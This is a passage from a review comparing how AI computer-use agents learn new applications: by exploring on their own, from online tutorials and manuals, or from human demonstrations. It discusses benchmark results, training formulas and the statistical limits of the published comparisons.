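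But the GIMP and LibreOffice figures come from partial searches. The researchers restricted the agent to the sections most relevant to the test, such as the Image and Colors menus in GIMP, and they say that exploring a real application completely could cost substantially more. The restriction also helped the agent, because somebody who knew what the tasks would be had chosen where it should look. An agent alone with a new expense application would have to search everywhere. Only the MiniWord result, 37%, followed a full search, and MiniWord is a deliberately small program.

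The search also depends on each restart restoring the starting point. Restarting does this for a desktop program with a sample file, but the expense application keeps its claims on the company's server, where they remain after the agent closes the window. If the agent tests Duplicate and then restarts, it finds a claim with two lines instead of one, and the next stored route may lead somewhere else. The company could provide a test copy and reset it between attempts, but somebody would have to set that up.

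Liu, Ding and colleagues addressed the replay problem in OS-Wizard, released in October 2026. Their agent explores inside a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, and saves snapshots of the machine's memory and disk at promising points. To return to a screen, it loads the nearest snapshot and replays only the remaining actions, checking each screen against a stored image. Snapshots alone cut the average replay from 15.7 actions to 14.2. Most of the reduction came from a simpler change, having the agent follow a branch to the end without restarting once it no longer splits, which brought the average down to 2.7.

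A snapshot can restore only what is inside the virtual machine. It would restore the expense application's window, but the claims on the server would stay as the agent left them. These leftover changes make exploration a less reliable way to learn. They can also do harm, which a later section covers.

### How much an explorer finds

A test of success on tasks says little about how much of an application the agent has seen. Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, measured this directly with a benchmark called UIExplore-Bench. They let agents loose in a closed copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and counted the distinct functions that came into view. If $F_t$ is the set of functions visible at step $t$, the score after $T$ steps is the size of their union:

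$$\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{T} F_t\right|$$

A function counts once, however often it appears, and links to a hundred different projects count as one function.

A non-technical novice, a software developer and an expert GitLab user each explored the site for about an hour, and their average served as the baseline. The researchers' own explorer, which took 2,000 actions per run, reached 77.2% of that average when it could read the page's underlying structure and 59.0% when it had only screenshots.

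The expert alone scored 114% with structured input and 117% from the screen, so the agent found about 68% and 50% as much as the expert, less than its own scores suggest. The structured-input score also counts functions that are in the page's code but hidden from view.

An agent can also see a control without learning what it does. With structured input, the agent in the study saw about 1,840 distinct functions on average but used about 600. It could have compared its guess about a function with the result only for those it used.

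The agent's method differs from OSExpert's. One model describes the page and proposes goals such as "create project", and another model carries them out. The explorer prefers goals that seem new and likely to open up further parts of the site. This method matters most when the site has little content at first. Nica and colleagues tested the site in three states: full of projects, without projects, and without projects or users. A simple program that followed every link in order scored 89.5% on the full site, ahead of the agent's 80.4%. On the site without projects or users, the program scored only 5.8%, because following links does not create an account or a project, while the agent scored 76.4%.

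An explorer that chooses its own goals can also miss something important through bad luck. In one version of the test, the researchers ran their agent from three random starting points. One run failed three times to create a project, and its preference for new goals then steered it away from trying again. That run performed no better than an agent that clicked at random on known controls. Most of the published scores come from single runs, and all come from one website, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the full and empty sites.

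In the expense application, an agent exploring for the first time would probably open most of the visible forms but miss some that depend on an earlier step. The project-code field under "Travel" is easy to find, but the form for appealing a rejected claim is much harder to reach because the agent would first need a claim that someone had rejected.

### Practice without a teacher

OSExpert saves most of what it learns as skills. SEAgent, a system by Sun and colleagues, instead has the agent practise and uses the results to change its weights. It starts with about 150 simple tasks that a language model invents from a description of the screen. In a presentation program, one might be "add a rectangle". If the agent succeeds, a panel appears with settings for colour and transparency. The system adds these to a guidebook and sets a harder task, such as adding a green rectangle that is 50% transparent.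 This continues for three rounds.

A second model watches each attempt and marks the first wrong step. Training makes the agent less likely to repeat that step and more likely to repeat the good ones before it. For a good step, the agent proposes eight actions, and each earns a reward $r^{(i)}$ for choosing the right type of action and for coming close to the right place. The training signal compares each reward with the rest of the group:

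$$A^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the eight proposed clicks hit the target and earn 2, and four miss badly and earn 1, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The hits get a signal of +1 and the misses −1, so the model shifts towards the hits.

On five OSWorld applications, practice raised the success rate from 11.3% to 34.5%. The gains elsewhere fit the argument for exploration better than OSExpert's modest results on OSWorld. With a newer starting model that had already trained on OSWorld-like tasks, practice added only three to five percentage points in three familiar programs. But in scientific software new to the model, practice raised the success rate from 12% to 23% in the molecular viewer ChimeraX and from 0% to 11% in the mapping program GRASS GIS.

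The result depends heavily on the model that marks the attempts. When that model declared a success on OSWorld tasks, it was right 74% of the time, which was accurate enough to raise the agent's score in the code editor VS Code from 13% to 38%. When Sun and colleagues used a larger general model as the judge instead, practice made the agent slightly worse. A person who demonstrates a train-fare claim usually knows whether it went through, but an exploring agent has to work that out and can train itself on mistakes if it gets the answer wrong.

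The tasks were also short. Sun and colleagues note that a human expert would need fewer than 20 steps for any of them. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) shows how quickly success can fall as routes get longer. The researchers built artificial applications with unfamiliar, randomly named icons. They trained one agent only to imitate correct routes, and another to imitate first and then practise by trial and error. Both nearly always reached a target one click away. At three clicks, the imitation-only agent succeeded 20% of the time and the agent that also practised succeeded 26% of the time. At seven clicks, the rates were 0.3% and 3%. Overall, they were 14.3% and 17.5%. Software had generated the routes for imitation, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of a person's judgement, but it does suggest that practice adds something that copying routes does not.

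### Giving the explorer a direction

The largest reported gain comes from an agent that had a lot of help exploring. Liu, Ding and colleagues used OS-Wizard to collect almost 11,000 successful attempts and trained a model on them, which raised its success rate on ScienceBoard, a test of using specialist scientific software, from 5.9% to 64.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they used to collect the attempts, scored 42.6%.

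The researchers also compared ways of collecting the data. Training on 10,000 examples from OS-Wizard's method led to 36.5% success, compared with 13.0% and 18.9% for the same number from two earlier automatic methods. A model trained on human data scored 9.5%, but the researchers don't say whether it had the same number of examples, so this is weak evidence against demonstrations. Branching exploration, in which the agent returns to a promising screen and tries something else, does seem worthwhile. In a separate test, examples collected this way led to 41.4% success, compared with 30.7% for the same number from single runs.

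OS-Wizard's headline figure reflects more than exploration, though, because its agent also had tutorials to guide it and could type commands straight into some programs. When it explored two of the scientific programs without documents, 76% of its branches reached the step limit without completing a task, and the researchers had to discard them. With the number of training examples held fixed, leaving out those that used commands cut the success rate from 55.0% to 26.6%.

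*VISUALSKILL* (2026) uses exploration in a smaller role. The system first writes app notes from the manual, then sends an agent into the live application to find what the manual leaves out or gets wrong, such as rarely used dialogs. It also reviews failed attempts to see which parts of the screen the agent misread. Exploration suits this work because the agent can check the manual's instructions against the application itself.

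Another way to limit the cost is to save less of what the agent finds. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), the agent explores a phone app and then writes a guide with at most eight skills. Each skill must describe a complete route with a visible sign of success. The agent records blocked or contradictory attempts in the guide as gaps. "Gap" would be a more accurate label for Convert than "failure", since the function may still work under other conditions.

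An agent can also explore once it has the user's task, as AppAgent did on smartphones. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that works in rounds. The agent attempts the task, notes what helped and what blocked it, and tests possible ways around the obstacle. When it finds a procedure that works, it tries the task again with that procedure available. The rounds continue until it completes the task or uses up its budget. In one example, the agent finds several ways to export a report and tries them until one preserves the text.

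This avoids a search through hundreds of irrelevant functions, but it gives up much of the breadth that made exploration attractive. An agent that stops as soon as it has filed one train fare will know little more about mileage claims than it could have learned from the colleague's recording.

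## The case for tutorials, videos and manuals that already exist

The vendor of the expense application has probably already explained how to use it. The vendor has help pages and may have filmed a tour for new customers, and bookkeepers who use the program may have posted their own videos. If an agent can learn from this material, nobody at the company has to record a claim, and the agent doesn't have to click the paperclip to find out what it does. A good explanation can also serve every customer, unlike a colleague's recording, which serves one office.

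Some of these explanations correct mistakes that an agent would otherwise make. *GUIDE* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing a picture's brightness in GIMP. An agent that knows Photoshop looks under the Image menu, where Photoshop keeps this control, but GIMP keeps it under Colors. A tutorial shows the agent the right menu straight away.

People clearly benefit from tutorials. For *VideoWebArena*, Jang, Li and colleagues (2024) filmed 74 tutorials for test copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and GitLab. For each of 74 tasks, one person then worked with the tutorial and another without it. On tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the tutorials raised people's success rate from 82.6% to 93.1% and cut their average number of steps from 12.0 to 6.1. Agents have had much more difficulty learning from the same videos.

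### From a ten-minute video to the next click

A video tutorial is long, but an agent needs only a few seconds of it at any given moment. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (November 2025) describes a way to find those seconds while the agent is working, without further training.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A language model turns this into a search query of fewer than ten words, leaving out file names and other personal details. The system takes the top 50 results from YouTube and keeps the English-language videos under ten minutes long. The language model then chooses up to ten of these based on their titles and descriptions. A vision-language model checks the transcript and ten frames of each video, and rejects any that don't show relevant work on Ubuntu, the version of Linux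 on the test machines.

A published video has no log of clicks, so the system has to infer them from changes on the screen. It samples two frames per second, picks out those where the picture has changed, and gives them to the vision-language model 20 at a time. If one frame shows an open menu and the next shows a search box, the model can infer which menu item the presenter clicked. It records each action's type, target, and start and end frames. A further pass removes actions unrelated to the tutorial's subject, such as aimless scrolling.

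The system then considers every run of two or more consecutive actions as a possible segment. A video with $N$ actions contains

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

such runs, so a video with 20 actions has 190. For each run, the model looks at the screens before and after. It either names a goal that the run achieves, such as finding every match for a search term, or reports that there isn't one. Another check discards segments whose actions don't achieve the stated goal.

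Before each action, the agent decides whether the segment it used last still applies. If not, it shortlists up to three segments from each video by their goals, compares their actions and opening screens, and chooses one or none. It sees the chosen segment's screenshots and actions while deciding what to do next. Keeping the same segment for as long as it applies stops the agent from switching between two presenters' methods halfway through a task.

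### What the segments added

The researchers tested this on 361 OSWorld tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the agent's model throughout. They found usable videos for 211 of them.

| Help for the agent | 211 tasks with videos | All 361 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 41.0% |
| Text tutorials from the web | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| Video transcripts | 46.7% | 41.0% |
| Whole videos, as one list of actions | 45.8% | not reported |
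| Video segments, one at a time | 50.3% | 43.1% |

The segments added 3.5 percentage points, or about seven tasks, and the published results give no margin of error. The gain disappeared with each simplification of the method. The agent scored 45.6% when it read the segments without their screenshots, 46.6% when the system kept the irrelevant actions, and 46.9% with only one video per task instead of an average of 3.6. These differences are also small, but they all suggest that an agent needs the right few seconds of footage and benefits little from having more to read.

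For the other 150 tasks, the agent had no usable video and worked as it would have without the system. Tutorials for those tasks may still exist, because the filter would reject a LibreOffice tutorial filmed on Windows even if every menu in it matched. Xie and colleagues searched YouTube for the same 361 tasks without such a rule and found videos for 299. Their system also keeps the best-ranked candidate even when the match is weak, so the share of tasks with a tutorial depends partly on how weak a match the developers will accept.

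Xie and colleagues turn each video into a description of the route through the software and a list of the controls to look for. These notes raised the average score of an agent based on the model Seed-1.8 from 37.1% to 44.6%. The route alone accounted for 6.8 of the 7.5 points, so the agent's main difficulty was finding the route rather than recognising the controls. But its score fell slightly, from 26.9% to 25.7%, on tasks that involved several applications. A second agent also did worse on these tasks, perhaps because a typical tutorial covers one program and does not show how to move work between programs.

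The November 2025 researchers also tested their segments on WebArena, where the success rates varied a great deal by site:

| Site | No help | Transcripts | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 44.8% | 44.6% | 47.1% |
| Shop administration | 56.1% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Discussion forum | 60.2% | 53.6% | 60.6% |
| GitLab | 33.9% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
| All four | 47.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |

The agent's success rose by 10.2 points on GitLab but barely rose on the forum, where it could already post and comment. Transcripts alone produced most of the GitLab gain but lowered success on the forum by 6.6 points, so unnecessary explanations can reduce an agent's performance.

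For this test, the researchers used the videos that Jang and colleagues had made for these sites instead of searching the web. The videos didn't match the test tasks exactly, but they showed the same copies of the websites, which makes them more like a coworker's demonstration than a stranger's video. The WebArena results are therefore weaker evidence for published tutorials than the OSWorld results.

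### The same films, a year earlier

When Jang and colleagues first gave these tutorial videos to an agent in 2024, it completed fewer tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 14.9% of WebArena tasks without tutorials and 9.9% when it received up to 60 frames and a transcript at every step. On VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark, it fell from 19.8% to 9.5%. It lost about a third of its successes on WebArena and half on VisualWebArena. The paper's abstract reports these decreases as 5% and 10.3%, which are percentage points and come from the less successful of two ways of presenting the videos.

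A written summary of each video lowered scores less, to 13.8% and 11.6%. GPT-4o ran on only a subset of the tasks to save computing, so the scores with and without tutorials may not cover the same tasks.

The agent often failed in ways that had little to do with the websites. It tried to click controls by name when its instructions required an ID number, issued several actions when it had to issue only one, or kept repeating the same step. The extra material seems to have distracted it from its basic instructions.

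Since the same videos helped an agent a year later, their content can't have been the problem in 2024. The later agent had a newer model and different software around it, which may explain part of the improvement. But unprocessed tutorials can still make agents do worse in 2026. When Xie and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-VL-8B plain lists of the actions in their videos, it scored 32.0%, compared with 33.9% with no help and 39.7% with their organised notes.

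*Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a model that processes both video and audio. The model completed 43.5% of OSWorld tasks with no tutorials and 38.7% with whole videos in its context. After training to extract written guidance from the videos, it completed 45.6%. The paper's full system, which also checks its own work and retries, completed 50.0%, but only 46.4% when the guidance came from silent versions of the videos. Presenters often explain why they are doing something, and the narration seems more useful to a model that processes the images at the same time.

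Sun and colleagues trained the model to write guidance by testing whether the guidance made correct actions more likely. For a piece of guidance $g$ and a task $q$ with a known correct trajectory of $T$ steps, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^* \mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<t}^*, g)$$

where $a_t^*$ is the correct action at step $t$ and $o_{\le t}$ stands for the screens so far. Suppose a task has two steps. With one piece of guidance, the agent gives the correct actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, for a reward of about −1.15. With another, it gives them 0.5 and 0.8, for a reward of about −0.46. Training then favours guidance like the second piece, which made the hard step easier.

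The correct trajectories came from AgentNet, a dataset from the OpenCUA project. According to Yoon and colleagues, that project employed 634 annotators for six months to collect about 22,000 tasks. The model therefore needed many recorded human demonstrations before it could make good use of free tutorials.

### Popular software and strong models

The programs with the most tutorials probably also appear most often in a model's training data. If so, an agent needs published videos less for these programs than for others, where videos are harder to find.

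Results with a stronger model support this. Sun and colleagues report that their system improved Google's Gemini-3.5-flash by 10% in relative terms, but little of that came from videos. On OSWorld, checking and retrying raised the model's score from 61.7% to 67.7% without any tutorials. It scored 67.4% with guidance it wrote itself from tutorials, and 68.7% with guidance from the smaller trained model. Tutorials helped slightly more on CUA-Gym, a less familiar set of tasks, where Gemini's own guidance raised the score from 50.1% to 52.7%.

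Other results are more favourable to videos. On a benchmark of Windows tasks, notes from Xie and colleagues' system raised the score of an agent that plans with GPT-5.2 from 49.0% to 59.2%. So a capable model can still learn from tutorials, but they are unlikely to help much with a spreadsheet program it already uses well. They may help most with thoroughly documented software that models have rarely used.

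### Reading the manual

Workplace software often has a manual even when few people have made videos of it. MAGE (Yoon and colleagues, October 2026) is a system that draws both plans and practice tasks from a manual.

To match a request with the manual, an embedding model turns each section into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_i$, that represents its meaning. It does the same for the user's request, $\mathbf{q}$. The system then compares their directions:

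$$\cos(\mathbf{q}, \mathbf{h}_i) = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_i\|}$$

A higher value means a closer match. The planner receives the five closest sections and the opening screenshot. Its plan stays fixed throughout the task, while the agent chooses each action based on what it sees.

In one spreadsheet task, an agent without a plan repeated the same three clicks 16 times and ran out of steps. With a plan based on the manual, it opened the right dialog with a keyboard shortcut and finished in five steps. It also finished when the same planner wrote a plan without the manual, but took seven steps, so in this case the manual saved only two steps.

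To test MAGE on software that agents may not know well, Yoon and colleagues wrote 30 tasks for the workplace messaging program Slack, without consulting the help pages that MAGE used. Over five runs, MAGE raised the average success rate of the agent UI-TARS-1.5 from 26.67% to 49.33% and that of EvoCUA from 32.67% to 51.33%. On five OSWorld applications, the gains were smaller, about 10 points for UI-TARS-1.5 and 6 for EvoCUA. The Slack gains are large for two small models, but they are less reliable than the OSWorld results because another AI model judged them from the last five screenshots, while OSWorld scores tasks by fixed rules.

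The researchers separated the effects of planning and training only for the spreadsheet program Calc:

| UI-TARS-1.5 on 47 Calc tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No plan, no extra training | 14.47% |
| Extra training only | 14.89% |
| Plan only | 25.53% |
| Both | 34.04% |

Reading helped even without practice, but practice helped only when the agent also had a plan at test time. The agent had plans to follow when it practised, so it may have learned to follow instructions more accurately without learning much about Calc. The two middle figures come from single runs, where one task is worth about two points.

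It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the manual. The planner has 27 billion parameters and the agent has 7 billion, so a plan brings in a larger model's general knowledge along with the contents of the manual. No published test gives a success rate for plans written without a manual. In the closest comparison, the planner received five randomly chosen sections, and the agent completed 13 of the 47 tasks, compared with an average of 16 with the five best matches and 7 with no plan. With the sections ranked sixth to tenth, which should be fairly relevant, it completed only 7. Random sections are unlikely to be truly better than these, so chance must have affected at least some results.

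### Twelve thousand actions in Slack

For the training stage, GPT-5.4 reads a section of the manual and writes up to two practice tasks, each with a plan. If a task needs something to work on, the model adds a preparatory task. From a help page about splitting an expense line, it might write "create a claim with one line for £200" and then "split that line into £150 and £50". Each task's result has to be visible on screen because a model judges success from screenshots. Its judgments matched OSWorld's official results on 80% of a sample of 114 office tasks.

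The agent attempts each task several times. A failed attempt earns nothing, and a successful attempt of $T$ steps earns

$$R = 1 + 0.1 \times \frac{T_{\max} - T}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

where $T_{\max}$ and $T_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest attempts at that task. If three attempts succeed in 20, 30 and 40 steps, they earn 1.1, 1.05 and 1. Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same task, much as SEAgent compared proposed clicks. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the task teaches the agent nothing. The plans matter here because they lead the agent to some successes that it can learn from.

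The practice involved a lot of clicking. For Slack, Yoon and colleagues report 339 attempts with an average of 35.26 steps, which makes

$$339 \times 35.26 \approx 12{,}000$$

actions in the interface, for a program whose help centre was available from the start. Only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The rough estimate given earlier for mapping the whole expense application by trial was 3,600 clicks. The same calculation gives larger totals for the other programs, shown here with the costs for UI-TARS-1.5:

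| Application | Attempts | Actions, approximately | Fees for commercial models | Hours of attempts | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 339 | 12,000 | $16 | 33 | 4 |
| GIMP | 536 | 19,000 | $29 | 27 | 4 |
| Impress (slides) | 609 | 19,000 | $31 | 27 | 8 |
| Writer (documents) | 710 | 20,000 | $34 | 26 | 9 |
| VS Code (code editor) | 1,417 | 57,000 | $91 | 73 | 35 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 1,665 | 50,000 | $80 | 71 | 24 |

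The fees are low, but they don't cover the processors, which were three Nvidia H100s for every program except VS Code. The approach saved human work because nobody had to record a demonstration.

In MAGE, the manual covered what to practise and roughly how, but the agent still had to try it thousands of times. The paper therefore doesn't show that a manual makes exploration unnecessary. A company could use only the plans, which require no practice in the application. On Calc, that would have produced a little over half of the gain. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Slack, where practice in a live workspace could send messages to real colleagues.

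### Where the manual and the screen disagree

Manuals also go out of date. When Yoon and colleagues replaced their 2021 Calc manual with one from 2010, the success rate fell from 34.04% to 25.53%. Removing a random quarter of the newer manual lowered it by the same amount. The old manual was still much better than no plan, which gave a success rate of 14.89%, perhaps because the basic functions of a spreadsheet change slowly. An online expense application may change faster, so its old help pages could be less useful.

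*ScienceCUA* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers six scientific programs whose documentation didn't always match the installed version. In one run with the astronomy program Celestia, the agent wasted steps following directions for an outdated interface. Some manuals also left out what the agent needed. For example, the guide to Lean 4, a program for checking mathematical proofs, rarely contains the specialised proofs the tasks required.

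Putting the raw documentation into the prompt raised the average success rate by only 1.5 to 3.4 points across four models. Converting it into skills, with separate reference pages for commands and syntax, raised it by 5.8 to 7.2 points. Li and colleagues then let two of the agents attempt 108 practice tasks. After a failure, the system checked whether a note was wrong or missing, looked up any missing information in the manual, and kept a change only if the agent then succeeded in a fresh session.

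xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 37.5% with no documentation, 44.7% after reading the manual, and 54.6% after this practice. It therefore gained more from testing and correcting its notes than from reading the manual. However, the practice relied on tasks written by the researchers and an automatic check of whether each attempt had succeeded, and a company with a new expense application would have neither.

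An agent that has to find its own documentation can also fail to find the right page. *DocOS* (2026) describes agents that opened the official site but stayed on a loosely related section, or relied on third-party blogs, which may be false or even malicious. Others started the task without looking anything up, and some reached the correct settings screen but failed to change the setting.

Even a current, accurate vendor manual won't contain the finance office's own rules. If the office wrote a guide to those rules, an agent could read it as it would the manual.

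## Which way of learning gives higher task success

Most of the experiments described so far compared one way of learning with no help, but Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways directly with AppAgent, the smartphone system from December 2023. They tested one agent on one set of tasks, first with notes from its own exploration and then with notes from watching a person. The agent completed more tasks with the notes from watching a person, but only five more.

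### Forty-five tasks on a phone

The researchers chose ten popular apps, including Gmail, Google Maps, Spotify and the shopping app Temu. They left the photo editor Lightroom out of the main comparison because it was hard to say when an edit was complete, so 45 tasks in nine apps remained. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The software drew a number over each control in the screenshot, so the agent could tap "5" instead of estimating a position on the screen.

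When exploring, the agent received a task and up to 40 steps. It compared the screens before and after each action, wrote down what the control did, and revised the note if it used that control again. It backed out of irrelevant pages, such as advertisements, and stopped once it had completed the task. For the demonstrations, a person used the app, and the agent described only the controls that person used. Both methods produced the same kind of notes and differed mainly in who chose what to press. The researchers also tested notes that people wrote by hand. During the test, the agent had 10 steps for each task.

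| Agent's notes | Tasks completed | Success rate | Average reward | Steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no numbered controls | 1 | 2.2% | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| None | 22 | 48.9% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| From exploration | 33 | 73.3% | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| From demonstrations | 38 | 84.4% | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Written by hand | 43 | 95.6% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Exploration clearly beat having no notes. It added 11 tasks, or 24 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval for that gain runs from 5 to 44 points. The advantage of demonstrations over exploration is much less certain:

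$$0.111 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{45} + \frac{0.844 \times 0.156}{45}} = 0.111 \pm 0.167$$

The interval runs from −6 to +28 points. Demonstrations could be far better than exploration or slightly worse.

This formula treats the results as coming from two separate sets of tasks. The agent attempted the same 45 tasks each time, so a paired test would suit the data better. McNemar's test ignores the tasks on which both versions of the agent succeeded or both failed, and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. It requires the result of every task, which an average doesn't supply. A score of 38 against 33 could mean that the agent with demonstration notes completed five tasks the explorer failed and failed none the explorer completed, or that those numbers were 12 and seven.

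The totals still limit the possible p-values. A split of five to none gives $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$, and a split of 12 to seven gives 0.36. Every other possible split gives a p-value between these two, so none falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (2026) reports the same five-task margin. A phone agent completed 33 of 84 tasks with a memory built by exploration and 28 without it. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.23, which is consistent with eight tasks gained and three lost.

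### Two results that favoured exploration

The explorer had a higher average reward, 5.1 against 4.7. The researchers based the reward on how close each page of an app was to the goal, so an agent that failed still got partial credit for where it ended up.

If every completed task earned the same reward, the published averages imply that this reward was about 5.5. The explorer's 12 failures would then have averaged about 4, and the seven failures of the agent that learned from demonstrations less than 1. This would mean that the explorer tended to fail near the goal and the other agent far from it, which is plausible because a demonstration shows one route through an application and little around it. But the maximum reward may have differed between tasks, in which case we can infer much less about the failures from the averages.

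The explorer also took fewer steps on average, 4.4 against 5.1, but these averages cover only completed tasks. The agent with demonstration notes completed at least five tasks that the explorer failed, and those may have been longer. If it also averaged 4.4 steps on the other 33, the extra five would have averaged 9.7, just under the limit of 10. Longer tasks could therefore explain the whole difference, but only barely.

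### The same test with a better agent

*AppAgent v2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2024) used this benchmark again. Its agent could also recognise text and icons missing from the phone's list of controls, and it kept its notes in a searchable store. It succeeded on 84.4% of tasks after exploring on its own and 93.3% after watching a person. On 45 tasks, that would be 38 and 42 successes.

A lead of four tasks is no more conclusive than a lead of five. The two studies aren't independent, because they share a benchmark and three researchers. Pooling them as if they were independent would put demonstrations about 10 points ahead, with an interval from roughly 0 to 20. Demonstrations probably had a modest advantage for agents of that period.

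The newer explorer also matched the success rate that the first AppAgent had reached with demonstrations, so eight months of engineering improved success as much as having a person show the agent what to do. Li and colleagues had also changed how the agent acted, so the gain can't be attributed to better exploration alone.

Both studies are dated because agents have improved since. *Instruction Agent* (2025) cites a rise in scores on one benchmark from 5.8% in April 2024 to 42.9% for a later OpenAI agent. Without notes, GPT-4 completed about half of AppAgent's short phone tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed most of the longer desktop tasks in *Work2Skill*. A current model may already know most of what either kind of notes taught GPT-4 about Gmail, so the gap between the two kinds could have shrunk, disappeared or reversed.

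Literature searches found no later study that tests one agent with both kinds of learning on the same tasks. Researchers usually test only one. *LearnAct* (2025), for example, tested phone agents with one, two or three human demonstrations per task and left learning from the agent's own successes to future work.

### Human and self-made training data

Developers who train models face a similar choice between recordings of people and attempts that agents make themselves. More data are available for this comparison, but training data mostly teach a model to use software in general, whereas the company in the expense example wants its agent to learn one application.

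*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used a simple program to click through phone apps and websites, with GPT-4o filling in any text boxes. GPT-4o then compared the screens before and after each click and inferred a task from the change. If clicking a paperclip opened a file picker, it might write "click the paperclip to choose a file" and then the broader task "attach a receipt to a claim". GPT-4o attempted the resulting tasks, and a scoring model rated each attempt from 1 to 5. Higher-rated attempts appeared more often in training.

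To compare exploration with human demonstrations, the researchers trained agents on 1,000 recordings of people doing phone tasks, taken from the AndroidControl dataset. Agents trained on OS-Genesis data, which comes from exploration, reached a little over 80% of the success rate of agents trained on the human recordings. If the human recordings led to 20 successes in 100 tasks, the OS-Genesis data would lead to at least 16. The human data may have had an unfair advantage because AndroidControl also supplied some of the test tasks.

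People were less useful for deciding what the agent should practise. Training on GPT-4o's attempts at 500 human-written tasks worked less well than training on the same amount of OS-Genesis data. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of the written tasks didn't fit the state of the app and that GPT-4o misunderstood others. They also found that people wrote varied tasks but carried them out with a narrow set of familiar actions. The explored data contained more varied actions, which supports the argument that an explorer reaches controls nobody would demonstrate.

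These agents were weak by current standards. The best agent trained on OS-Genesis data completed 17.4% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on a simulated phone.

A comparison from February 2026 found no advantage for human data. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, trained three small models in several ways and tested them on OSWorld. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks, out of 214:

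| Model | No extra training | Tasks invented by a model | Human data | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V-9B | 1 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 | 12 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 38 | 35 | 44 |

The differences in results between human data and invented tasks are too small to mean much, and neither made much difference for the strongest of the three models. In OS-Wizard's comparison, described earlier, human data did worse than every automatic method.

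ANCHOR's own method, which combines human judgement with exploration, came first with all three models. Strong agents first completed 168 tasks, and people checked that each run met the request, took no detours and caused no harmful side effects. A model then picked three to five points in each run where the screen offered something new, such as a newly opened dialog, and proposed different tasks for an agent to try from there. This produced 1,777 successful attempts at an average cost of $0.47. The number of attempts may explain part of the lead, but branching from a checked run also keeps the agent from wandering.

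In a related approach, *CUA-Master* (2026) starts with workflows that people really use and has software expand them into harder tasks. For training, at least, it may be a mistake to treat humans and agents as alternatives.

### Why separate gains do not make a ranking

Direct comparisons are rare, and gains from separate studies may not be comparable. With notes from demonstrations, GPT-5.5 gained 25 percentage points in *Work2Skill*'s test of personal office work. OSExpert's small model gained about 27 points from exploration, and one of MAGE's agents gained about 23 in Slack from a manual. Ranking the methods by these gains would put exploration first, demonstrations second and manuals third.

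But the ranking depends on how improvement is calculated, because the agents had different starting success rates. GPT-5.5 started at 23%, OSExpert's model at 3% and MAGE's agent at 27%. By the share of previous failures each method turned into successes, demonstrations rank first at 33%, manuals second at 31% and exploration last at 28%. Neither ranking is more correct. The models also differed greatly in size, and only GPT-5.5 had notes made from the same tasks it was tested on.

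The length of the tasks matters too. *Instruction Agent* models success on a task of $n$ steps as the product of the chances of getting each step right:

$$P_{\text{success}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Suppose notes raise the chance of a correct step from 95% to 98%. Success on a 10-step task would rise from 60% to 82%, a gain of 22 points. On a 35-step task, it would rise from 17% to 49%, a gain of 32 points. Real agents can recover from a wrong step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how the same notes can look much better on one benchmark than on another.

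The rest of the system can also affect success more than the notes do. In AppAgent, numbering the controls helped the agent complete 21 more tasks, almost twice the gain from adding exploration afterwards. On the 84 phone tasks in *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, two systems that both used knowledge from exploration completed 33 and 47. That 14-task gap is nearly three times the weaker system's gain from its exploration memory.

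Rerunning an old test on the same apps may not give comparable results, because updates to the apps can change the test. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps, and only 44% kept exactly the same route. Three trained models did noticeably worse on the newer versions, even when guided by correct routes from the older ones.

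### Does help matter most in unfamiliar software?

If general training leaves out much of what an agent needs in a particular app, as Han and colleagues also argue, any kind of help should matter most in the apps the model knows least. A comparison within a single study can test this prediction.

Demonstrations in *Work2Skill*, the manual in MAGE and practice in SEAgent all added more points on less familiar work, so this pattern is not evidence that one source of learning is better than the others.

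Demonstrations help more on unfamiliar software partly because agents have more room to improve there. In *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5 gained about three times as many points from demonstrations on personal office work as on common desktop tasks, but the share of failures removed was 33% on office work and 26% on desktop tasks. For two of the other models, that share was about twice as large on office work, and for the smallest model it was slightly lower. The pattern is also partly circular, because researchers tend to infer that software is unfamiliar from a low starting score.

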